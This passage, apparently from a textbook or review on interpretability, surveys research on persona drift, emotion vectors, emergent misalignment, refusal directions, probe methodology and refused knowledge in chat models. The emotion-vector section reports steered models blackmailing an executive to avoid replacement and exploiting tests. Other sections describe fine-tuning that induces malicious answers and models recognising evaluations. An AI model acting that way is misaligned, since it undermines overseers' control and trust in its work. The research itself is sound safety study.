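Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model to the assistant's region but "only loosely tethers" it there, meaning that an ordinary conversation can move the model out even if the user is not trying to manipulate it. They simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models stayed close to the assistant's region in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away when the simulated user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI.

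The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's next position on the axis, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model moved from its previous position. The position apparently depends more on what the user just wrote than on where the model was before. A long emotional conversation keeps the model far from the assistant's position because the user keeps sending emotional messages.

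Being far from the assistant raises the risk of harmful answers but does not by itself make a model harmful. In a test where the model first played a role and then received a harmful question, its position during the role-play correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers.

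To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for the projection onto the axis. If **v** is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum, a hidden state **h** becomes

**h** − **v** · min(**h**·**v** − τ, 0)

The earlier toy state (3, 1) has a projection of 2.6 onto the direction (0.6, 0.8). With a minimum of 3, the formula adds 0.4 times the direction, which gives (3.24, 1.32), whose projection is 3. A state with a projection of 3.5 would stay the same. When Lu and colleagues applied this formula in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, harmful responses to the role-playing prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. They chose the layers and the minimum using these same evaluations, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

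### Emotion vectors

Representing the emotions of a story's characters helps a model predict what they will do next. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an assistant made by Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words and told it not to use the word or a direct synonym.

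The researchers averaged the hidden states over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then over all the stories for each emotion. They then subtracted the average over all emotions from each emotion's average. They also removed the components that accounted for half the variance in emotionally neutral dialogues, because these could reflect differences unrelated to emotion. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

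The vectors responded to meaning as well as to particular words. The reading for "terrified" was higher in the later layers when a user reported taking 8,000 milligrams of a painkiller than when the user reported taking 1,000, although the prompts differed by only one digit. The first principal component of the vectors separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions and correlated with people's ratings of pleasantness at 0.81. The second correlated with ratings of intensity at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this result as a basic check, since even simple word embeddings might show the same structure.

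The steering experiments are more informative. In one scenario, the assistant learns from company emails that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it has to write code that passes tests that no honest solution can pass. The table shows how often the model blackmailed the executive or wrote code that exploited the tests when steered with vectors 5% as long as a typical hidden state.

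| Steering | Blackmail | Exploiting the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so unpleasant emotion in general does not explain the figures. When steered towards "desperate" in the coding task, the model wrote calm, orderly text while it exploited the tests. An emotion vector can therefore change what a model does without the emotion showing in its output.

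Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions and stress that the results do not show that the model feels anything. The model uses almost the same vectors for whoever is speaking, whether or not it is the assistant, and a second set, nearly perpendicular to the first, for the other speaker in the conversation. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, not a lasting mood.

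#### Before and after post-training

To find out what post-training changed, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the emotion readings of the base and final models at the last token before the assistant's answer. Both models received the same prompts, some neutral and some emotionally challenging, such as questions about being shut down. The correlation between the two models' readings was 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones, so the base model's readings account for about 69% of the variance in the final model's readings on neutral prompts and 45% on challenging ones.

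Post-training changed the emotion readings in much the same way for both kinds of prompt, with a correlation of 0.90. It raised the readings for quiet, inward emotions such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and lowered them for expressive ones, both pleasant ("playful", "enthusiastic") and unpleasant ("spiteful"). When a user called the model basically perfect, the base model's reply described feeling flattered, while the final model's reply described feeling a bit uncomfortable with such praise. The similar change across prompts resembles the nearly constant shift that narrow fine-tuning can add to every hidden state, although here the training was broad and the measurement covered only emotion readings.

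The researchers applied the same vectors to both models, so the comparison cannot show whether post-training also rotated the emotion directions. They assumed that the vectors mean the same thing in both models, and the high correlations support that assumption.

One study warns against training a model simply to stop expressing negative emotions, because this might leave the model's representations of those emotions in place and teach it to conceal them. The concealment could then spread to other kinds of dishonesty. Training a model to deny its internal states raises the same concern. This is a prediction, as the study did not train a model this way.

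Sofroniew and colleagues looked for emotions that a character has but does not show. A linear probe trained on dialogues in which a speaker hides an emotion identified the hidden emotion from 15 options 76% of the time, compared with 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents, the passages that scored highest on the probe had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe learned quirks of the artificial dialogues, so they do not count this result as evidence of a lasting hidden emotion.

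### How narrow fine-tuning can shift a whole character

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a general way to measure changes in a model's character. It uses a persona vector, which is the average hidden state of responses that show a trait minus the average of responses that do not. For example, if the averages are (3, 2) for flattering responses and (1, 2) for frank ones, the persona vector is (2, 0). If fine-tuning then moves a model's average hidden state from (1, 2) to (2, 2.5), the model has moved halfway towards flattery along this vector. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait or to steer the model away from it.

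Fine-tuning can move a model along such directions even when the training data never mention the trait. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o, after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but in 6% on a wider set of 48.

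Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Good advice on the same subjects did not cause it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers also caused it, although a reward carries far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training draws on a representation the model already has.

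To find features that affect misalignment in GPT-4o, researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on pretraining text. They ranked the features by how much more active they became after fine-tuning on bad advice, then steered with each of the top 1,000. The feature that affected misalignment most responds, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding its vector made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm.

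This explains how training on a narrow topic can have broad effects. A character who gives bad advice about cars is more likely than a helpful assistant to produce the training examples, so strengthening that character lowers the loss. But the same character also behaves badly in conversations about money or politics and, as with the cake direction, the training data contain nothing to discourage this.

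The toxic persona entry became noticeably stronger when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although measured misalignment was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. It was easy to reverse. Thirty-five training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, reduced it to 0.1%, and the same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

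The same fine-tuning also weakens the assistant's character. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the entries whose strength had fallen the most. The top one responds to explanatory articles on the web and, in conversations, to the token that opens each assistant reply. Steering towards it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models and left their answers coherent. Steering the original model away from many of the entries that best restored alignment did little harm, so losing the assistant's character may not be enough to make a model malicious. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that some characters far from the assistant are harmless.

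#### One direction for several kinds of bad advice

Different narrow datasets seem to move a model in a similar direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites earlier work that found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models. It also reports that three fine-tuned versions of one small Qwen model shared three of their five most important attention heads. Nadaf compared three versions of Qwen2.5 14B, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme sports. After he subtracted what all updates of this kind have in common, the similarity between their shifts was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random updates.

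Nadaf also tested whether the structure existed before the fine-tuning. He had the original chat model read identical responses, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious, so the difference between the hidden states reflected only the described speaker. This gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects. The average overlap between these subspaces was 0.51, where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008.

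When Nadaf removed the shared subspace from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the shared subspace to the original model without fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. The shared subspace overlaps with the assistant direction of Lu and colleagues (a cosine of 0.57), but removing only the part perpendicular to that direction worked just as well.

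Removing the subspace during training may have blocked more than the spread of misalignment, because it also prevented the model from learning the bad advice itself. Removing it after fine-tuning eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. And because Nadaf started from a chat model, his results can't show that pretraining created the subspace. The autoencoder used by Wang and colleagues is better evidence that pretraining did, since OpenAI trained it on the base version of GPT-4o. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a base model's hidden states for a question could be used to predict how aligned the answer would be after narrow fine-tuning.

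The behaviour is less robust than the early results suggested. Betley and colleagues found that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when the training data presented the insecure code as material for a security course. In Nadaf's model, the security-course version led to slightly more misalignment (4.5% to 8.0%) than the original (1.8% to 5.2%). Mixing in other data can also prevent the effect. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers fine-tuned six models on half bad advice and half ordinary conversations, and only one became significantly misaligned, at 18%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that a single rate does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

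### Refusal and the search for a safety subspace

A few directions account for much of a chat model's tendency to refuse. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction strongly influences whether a model refuses, and later work found that several directions contribute. Du and colleagues showed that these directions can change with training.

Some developers of safety methods assume that safety has its own subspace, which they could protect while fine-tuning changed everything else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (ICLR 2026).

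The researchers subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version to get the alignment update, whose leading singular directions are the usual candidates for a safety subspace. They then fine-tuned each aligned model separately on mathematics problems and on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new update that lay within the candidate subspace. The table compares the leading half of the directions with a random half. The harm score runs from 1 to 5, and higher is worse.

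| Model | Maths accuracy, leading half | Maths accuracy, random half | Harm score, leading half | Harm score, random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.25 | 0.22 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.26 | 0.25 | 2.61 | 2.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1.66 | 1.48 |

In every model, the leading directions carried more of both the useful and the harmful learning, so they are not exclusive to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update in these directions has a large effect on behaviour. In Llama 2 7B, however, the directions mattered more for safety than for mathematics. The leading half kept 52% of the rise in harmfulness and the random half 25%, while for the gain in mathematics the figures were 60% and 50%.

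A second experiment tested the idea as a defence. The researchers mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data, at 20% of the total, and removed the candidate subspace from the resulting update. Harmfulness and mathematical ability declined together. Removing the candidate subspace reduced mathematical ability more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate.

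Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates directly and found that the harmful and mathematical updates overlapped most. This is evidence against a separate safety subspace. Alignment and harmful fine-tuning should both change such a subspace, in opposite ways, so their updates should overlap more with each other than with the mathematical update. The results were similar for a model they had trained for safety with DPO.

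#### Overlap in the hidden states

In the last experiment, the researchers ran 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models and compared the subspaces that held most of the hidden states' magnitude. The subspaces for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics subspace. The researchers concluded that "safety alignment is not linearly separable" in language models.

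That conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. Suppose two harmful prompts have the hidden states (4, 1) and (−4, 1), and two harmless ones have (4, −1) and (−4, −1). In each pair, the first coordinate accounts for 94% of the total squared length, so the two pairs have the same leading direction and overlap perfectly. Yet the second coordinate separates harmful from harmless without error. As in the earlier test on science questions, the relevant information can lie outside the leading directions.

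The evidence for refusal directions does not conflict with the main result of Ponkshe and colleagues, who make a similar point in an appendix. Steering experiments show that some directions strongly affect refusal in a particular model and for particular prompts. The directions in a safety subspace would have to meet a much stricter standard, affecting only safety and continuing to do so after further training.

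In Nadaf's experiments, removing the persona subspace from the hidden states during fine-tuning prevented misalignment, but blocking weight changes along the same subspace left the misalignment rate at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block. Many different weight changes can move a hidden state along one direction, and the same weights are also used for other tasks. A developer who finds a direction that influences refusal therefore cannot assume that freezing the matching part of the weights will keep the model safe.

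## What a successful probe does and does not show

A successful linear probe shows that a property can be predicted from the hidden states. It does not show that the model uses the property, or even that the hidden states represent the property rather than something correlated with it. Much of the evidence about suppressed concepts comes from probes, so its strength depends on how researchers build the probes and what they compare them with.

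### Building a probe

Researchers run the model on a set of texts, record one hidden state for each, and stack these states as the rows of a matrix A. A list y holds the value of the property for each text. Ridge regression then gives the weights

w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy

and the prediction for a new hidden state h is w·h, once the averages have been subtracted from A and y. These weights minimise the squared error plus λ times the squared length of w, so a larger λ keeps them smaller. If three one-number states are −1, 0 and 1 and their values are −2, 0 and 2, then AᵀA is 2 and Aᵀy is 4. With λ = 0 the weight is 4/2 = 2, which fits the data exactly, and with λ = 2 it is 4/4 = 1. For yes-or-no properties, researchers usually fit a logistic regression, but the rest of the procedure is the same.

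Shrivastava and Holtzman used this formula to predict answers that chat models normally refuse to give. For each of 939 occupations, they gave the model the words "This document describes" followed by the occupation, and recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer. They fitted a separate probe for each layer, choosing λ by repeatedly leaving out one training example and checking how well a probe fitted to the others predicted it. They reported the correlation between predictions and answers on held-out items for the best layer.

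Picking the best layer on the same items used for the final score makes that score too high. With 80 held-out items, the correlation for a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.11, and the best of 32 independent useless probes would average about 0.23. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar, so their probes are not independent. Choosing the layer on a third set of items would avoid the inflation.

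A probe's reading also depends on the prompt and the token at which it is taken. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, trained probes for states such as wellbeing and interest in eight chat models, then asked the models to rate those states from 0 to 9. Asking for a rating moved the probe's reading at the start of the reply by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same position after an ordinary message. A question about the length of the previous answer moved it just as far. A neutral sentence like the one about occupations avoids asking about the property, but the probe may then miss information that the model computes only when asked.

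### Why the test items must be new

A linear probe for a model with 4,096 dimensions has 4,096 weights. Fitting 320 examples exactly means solving 320 equations in those weights, so unless some of the hidden states are linear combinations of others, there are infinitely many solutions whatever the labels are. For example, the weights (5, −3, 0) exactly fit the states (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1) with the labels 5 and −3. If we swap the labels, the weights (−3, 5, 0) fit exactly. Perfect accuracy on the training examples is therefore not evidence that the model represents the property being probed.

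A probe should be tested on entities that were not in its training data, not just on new questions. Suppose a data set has eight questions about each of 40 people, and a random split puts some questions about every person in both the training and test sets. A probe can then learn to recognise each person and repeat that person's label. Keeping all the questions about each person in the same set prevents this.

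Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise in this way. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used the same one in every sentence. A linear probe correctly predicted 71.2% of these labels on new sentences, because most of the words had appeared in the probe's training data.

### Information from the prompt and from the weights

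A model computes its hidden states from the prompt. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proves that the hidden states therefore cannot contain more information about a property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun, than the text itself does. A probe's success can only show how easy that information is to extract. The paper also compares the language model BERT with a fixed vector for each word in eleven languages, and estimates that BERT offers more information about parts of speech in only five.

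If a probe predicts a fact that isn't in the prompt, the information must come from the model's weights or from the probe's own training. For example, the sentence "This document describes librarians" doesn't mention what librarians earn, but a probe might still predict their income. Holding out librarians from the probe's training data ensures that the probe hasn't memorised their income, but it could still generalise from other occupations. A probe trained on the incomes of doctors and nurses can learn that hidden states of medical occupations go with certain incomes, and so make a good guess for surgeons even if the model never read anything about surgeons' pay.

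Much of what a probe finds about place names can come from the words alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a linear probe on the token embeddings of Pythia-160M, before any layer has acted, explains about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates. The figure was still about 38% after the embeddings had passed through layers with random weights. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, although the difference was reliable by the end of the network. Most of the geographic information the probe could read was therefore already in the embedding table, as the co-occurrence theory would predict.

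### What each control rules out

**Random labels** can test a probe in two ways. If researchers shuffle the labels among the examples and refit the probe, accuracy on new items should fall to chance. If it doesn't, information is leaking from the training items to the test items, or one label is so common that always guessing it gives high accuracy. Hewitt and Liang's control task instead uses random labels with a regularity that a probe could memorise. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

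| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random ones | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network and the linear probe are almost equally accurate, but the large network's accuracy is much weaker evidence about the hidden states, because that network could have learned nearly any labelling of the words.

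The control should match the shortcut a probe is likely to take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), some positions in the text had higher success rates than others, so a probe could predict success just by recognising the position. Shuffling labels only among states at the same position removed this advantage, and all 50 probes still beat their controls. Selectivity also depends on how easily a probe can recognise words from the hidden states, so it does not measure the probe alone. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the model was untrained.

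Probing an untrained copy of a model shows how accurate a probe can be when the model has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing, but none did reliably better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Even a random network's activations retain information about whether a review contained words like "awful". Beating a random guess is therefore no evidence that BERT represents sentiment, though the result doesn't rule out that it does.

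Even in a trained model, a probe can succeed by detecting **correlated attributes** instead of the one it is meant to detect. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, took 750 questions from three data sets, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. A probe on Qwen3 14B identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. After the researchers subtracted everything they could predict linearly from the data set, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about the same as guessing.

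This experiment shows that the original 100% accuracy doesn't prove the model represents the kind of reasoning, but it doesn't show that the representation is absent. Each kind of reasoning came from its own data set, so removing the data set also removed the kind of reasoning, and accuracy would have collapsed even if the model did represent it. A better design would use several kinds of reasoning within one data set. Researchers can also train a classifier on the text alone. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this with short sequences of characters, and *Excess Separability* (2026) calls for the strongest classifier that surface features allow.

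**A model never trained on the material** is the most direct control for a fact absent from the prompt. Ideally, it has the same design and the same training text, minus the documents that state the fact. If a probe works equally well on that model, those documents were not needed for the probe to succeed. Few researchers can afford to pretrain a second large model, but a checkpoint saved before the model reached the documents is a close substitute. This control still needs care, because other text can sometimes supply the missing fact, as it did for the order of the months in word embeddings.

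### Measuring how easily a property can be read

A probe's accuracy doesn't show how hard it is to learn to predict the labels from the hidden states. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In their online code, the sender transmits a first block of labels without compression. The sender and receiver both train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to encode and decode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat. Each compressed label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave it.

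Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and the first 100 take one bit each to encode. If a probe trained on those 100 gives every later label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 take 0.15 bits each, and the total description length is about 237 bits. If it gives them only 0.6, the total is about 763. Both probes might reach the same accuracy after training on all the data, but the first learned the pattern from far fewer examples. For one layer of the language model ELMo, Voita and Titov found an accuracy of 97.5% for real parts of speech and 91.9% for random ones. The description lengths differed much more clearly, at 96,000 bits for the real ones and 515,000 for the random ones.

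Usable information makes the choice of probe part of the definition. For a family V of allowed predictors, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define it as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) that the family can reach without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can reach with X. For linear predictors with a fixed normal error, this is proportional to R², the share of variance explained.

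The four points from French and English texts described earlier show why the choice of probe family matters. Logistic probes can extract zero bits about which language a text is in, but a family that includes the squared difference between the coordinates can extract the one bit available.

This also resolves the puzzle that Pimentel and colleagues raise. Computation cannot add information in the ordinary sense, but it can make information usable. For example, an encrypted message contains the sender's plans, and decrypting it makes them readable. Similarly, a linear probe's accuracy may rise from one layer to the next because the model has made information already in the prompt more usable.

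### A refused attribute read through a permitted one

Suppose a chat model answers questions about salaries but refuses to estimate whether people in an occupation gamble heavily. In an invented set of 100 occupations, salary and heavy gambling are related as follows.

| | Little gambling | Heavy gambling |
|---|---|---|
| High salary | 40 | 10 |
| Low salary | 10 | 40 |

The hidden states contain the salary level and nothing else relevant to gambling. A probe trained to predict gambling will predict "little" for high salaries and "heavy" for low ones, and will be right for about 80% of new occupations. It passes most of the controls. Its accuracy falls to 50% when the labels are shuffled, and also when the model is untrained, provided the names alone don't reveal the salary. A probe trained on the base model also works on the chat model if fine-tuning didn't change the salary direction.

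Only the control for correlated attributes reveals the problem. Salary alone predicts gambling with 80% accuracy. Each gambling label starts with one bit of uncertainty, and knowing the salary reduces this to 0.72 bits, so the hidden state provides 0.28 bits of information about gambling. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines a conditional version of this measure, the information usable beyond what another variable provides. Here the hidden state provides zero bits beyond salary. If we test the probe on ten occupations from each cell of the table, so that salary no longer predicts gambling, its accuracy drops to 50%.

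An intervention could also mislead. If someone gets the model to answer, it may well estimate the gambling rate from the salary. Adding the probe's vector to the hidden states would then change the model's answers about gambling, even though it has no separate representation of gambling. A developer could not erase gambling from these hidden states without also erasing salary.

### Readable and used

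The usual way to test whether a model uses a property is to remove the probe's direction from the hidden states and see whether the model gets worse. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this removes less information than it seems to. Suppose a hidden state holds the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate disables the probe, but a new probe can read y from the second. If the model also reads the first coordinate, its performance collapses even though the hidden state still contains y. If the model reads the second coordinate instead, its performance doesn't change, even though the model depends completely on y.

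In small models trained on tasks such as counting open brackets, refitted probes recovered their original accuracy in every case Jiang checked. Jiang then removed one direction after another until no linear probe could beat chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. This is good evidence that the models needed something in the removed subspace, though that subspace could contain more than the target property. Probes also worked best several layers after the layer where removing their direction did the most damage.

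In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer models to close brackets in the right order. Probes could decode the number of open brackets, but removing the direction that encoded it had no effect on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for blocking a random link. By Jiang's argument, the removal result is evidence that the models don't use the number only if a probe refitted after the removal also fails to decode it. Sharma and colleagues' other interventions suggest that the number of open brackets does affect which positions the models attend to.

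Larger models show the same gap. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) finds that probes can often identify a word's category from Qwen3 14B's representations, but the directions they find only weakly influence the model's predictions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a truth probe into sparse autoencoder features. Features chosen partly by their activity in real texts changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as those closest to the probe's direction.

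A probe can also give the right answer where the model gives the wrong one. Even then, the information may still reach the output scores, as *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) explains. Suppose the score for "yes" is always 3, while the score for "no" is 2 when "no" is correct and 1 otherwise. The model always answers "yes", but anyone who sees the scores can work out the right answer. Researchers should therefore also train a probe on the output scores.

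### Four kinds of evidence

Studies of suppressed concepts also use generative probes, which are decoders trained to write free text from one layer's hidden states. They can give answers that a number or category couldn't express, but they are much more powerful than linear probes. A decoder that detects France in a hidden state can write "Paris" from what it learned in training, even if the hidden state doesn't encode Paris.

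| Evidence | What success supports | What else could explain it | Useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on the tuned model | The property is linearly readable after fine-tuning | The probe learned a correlated attribute, or a pattern in its labels | New entities; a predictor that sees only permitted attributes |
| Probe carried over from the base model | A direction that tracked the property before fine-tuning still does | A correlated attribute kept its direction | The same predictor; comparison with a refitted probe |
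| Generative probe | A decoder can produce the information when given the hidden states | The decoder already knew the answer or learned it in training | A decoder that gets only the entity's name |
| Causal intervention | Changing the hidden states in this way changes the output | The change affects other concepts or opens an unusual route to the output | Random changes of the same size; a refitted probe after removal |

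A base probe is the best of the four for showing that fine-tuning left something in place, because it was never fitted to the tuned model. Only an intervention tests whether the model uses what a probe finds, and it needs a strict baseline. When Martorell and Bianchi steered two small Llama models along their probes' directions, steering had a larger effect on the ratings than any of 20 random directions in only four of eight cases.

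### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

A failed linear probe shows only that this probe could not recover the property at the layer and token examined. The information may be at another token or in a non-linear form. If the probe was trained on the base model, fine-tuning may also have rotated the direction it uses.

A probe may also do poorly because it was trained on too few examples. Suppose a yes-or-no concept moves a hidden state by 1 or −1 along one direction, and each of the state's 4,096 dimensions has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that used the exact direction would be right 84% of the time. A probe trained on 320 examples, using ridge regression with a very large λ, would be right about 61% of the time, because small errors in thousands of irrelevant weights add up. With 40,000 examples, it would be right 83% of the time.

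Pimentel and colleagues show that the uncertainty about a property, minus a probe's average loss in predicting it, is a lower bound on the information the hidden states contain about that property. A better probe can raise this bound, but a probe's failure doesn't set an upper limit. They therefore recommend the best-performing probe available, while Hewitt and Liang prefer selective ones. Researchers should use a simple probe to show that a property is easy to read, but they should claim that training has removed it only if the strongest probes they can build fail to find it.

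To claim that a model no longer represents a concept, researchers also need to test the probe itself. They can apply the same procedure, with the same number of examples, to a property that the model is known to represent about as strongly as it once represented the concept. If the probe fails there too, its failure on the original concept is not evidence that the concept is absent.

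## What remains readable after a model is trained to refuse or deny

In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg showed that gender associations can stay readable in word embeddings after researchers try to remove them. The best-known method of "debiasing" found a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she" and subtracted it from words like "nurse", which then lay equally close to both pronouns. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations in the original embeddings, half male and half female, and used an algorithm to sort their debiased vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words.

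The method removed the direction that researchers used to measure the bias, but words with similar associations stayed close together. The information was still readable from other directions, just as a refitted probe can read a value from a second coordinate.

When a chat model is trained to refuse a question, the loss depends only on the model's output. There is therefore less reason to expect the answer to disappear from the hidden states than with a method designed to delete a direction from them.

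### Answers a chat model refuses to give

Shrivastava and Holtzman tested this on three chat models: Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B and Yi 6B. They asked roughly a dozen numerical questions about each of 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. For example, they asked for a country's average IQ and the share of people in an occupation who have a criminal record. Many of these quantities are ill-defined or impossible to measure reliably. The models refused 63% of the questions on average, but the rate varied greatly between questions and models.

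| Question about an occupation | Gemma 2 9B refused | Gemma 2 2B refused | Yi 6B refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who regularly lie at work | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Share with a criminal record | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Average IQ | 80% | 84% | 22% |
| Share of women | 10% | 100% | 7% |
| Yearly income | 0% | 100% | 93% |

The researchers elicited numerical answers from the models and trained linear probes to predict those answers from the hidden state for a neutral sentence naming the country, occupation or person.

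For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the correlation between predictions and elicited answers was around 0.7 for most attributes (about 49% of the variance in the answers) and above 0.9 for some (over 81%). The two smaller models did clearly worse, though many of their correlations were around 0.6. The probes worked best for countries and much less well for political leaders and invented people. An invented person has no real income, so the model's answer can depend only on the name and on how the question is asked.

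The wording of the request also affected the results for real entities. Shrivastava and Holtzman elicited answers in two ways, and the probes usually predicted one set better than the other. With the first method, taking the hidden states from the eliciting prompt raised nearly all the correlations by more than 0.1. The researchers regard this gain as small and infer that the answers mostly reflect information the models already represent. But a rise from 0.7 to 0.8 raises the explained variance from 49% to 64%, so the model may well compute part of its answer only when it processes the question.

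#### Probes from the base model

The second experiment tested whether these representations existed before the chat training. The researchers asked the base models the same questions, which they answer without refusing, and trained probes to predict those answers from the base models' hidden states. They then applied the probes, without refitting, to the chat models' hidden states and compared the predictions with the chat models' elicited answers.

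For many attributes, especially those of countries, the base-model probes did about as well as probes trained on the chat models. They did much worse for political leaders and invented people. Where they failed, probes trained on the chat model often failed too, and those shared failures don't show that chat training moved or erased a clear representation. The successes are good evidence that some directions survived chat training and still predict what the chat model would output.

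#### Do the models use the information?

The third experiment asked the chat models to compare two entities, for example to say which of two countries has more income inequality. The models usually refuse such questions too, so the researchers elicited these answers as well. They sampled 15,000 pairs for each attribute and turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. This model gives each entity a score *s* and assumes that

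P(A chosen over B) = *e*^*s*(A) / (*e*^*s*(A) + *e*^*s*(B))

If the model chooses A over B 73% of the time, for example, A's score is 1 higher than B's.

For the larger Gemma, the rank correlation between these scores and the probes' predictions exceeded 0.7 for two attributes of occupations, average IQ and the share of women. This supports the claim that a model's numbers and its comparisons agree. Shrivastava and Holtzman go further and conclude that the models actively use the information that the probes find, but they did not change the hidden states to see whether the comparisons changed. They also reported the highest correlation over all layers. The larger Gemma refused only 10% of the questions about the share of women, so that attribute is hardly an example of refused knowledge.

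#### What else the probes could be reading

The study's labels are all model outputs, so a high correlation shows that a probe can predict the model's answer about an occupation's average IQ, whether or not that answer is true. Such labels are right for studying suppression, because a model can refuse to repeat a prejudice as well as a fact. However, the study offers no evidence about the occupations themselves.

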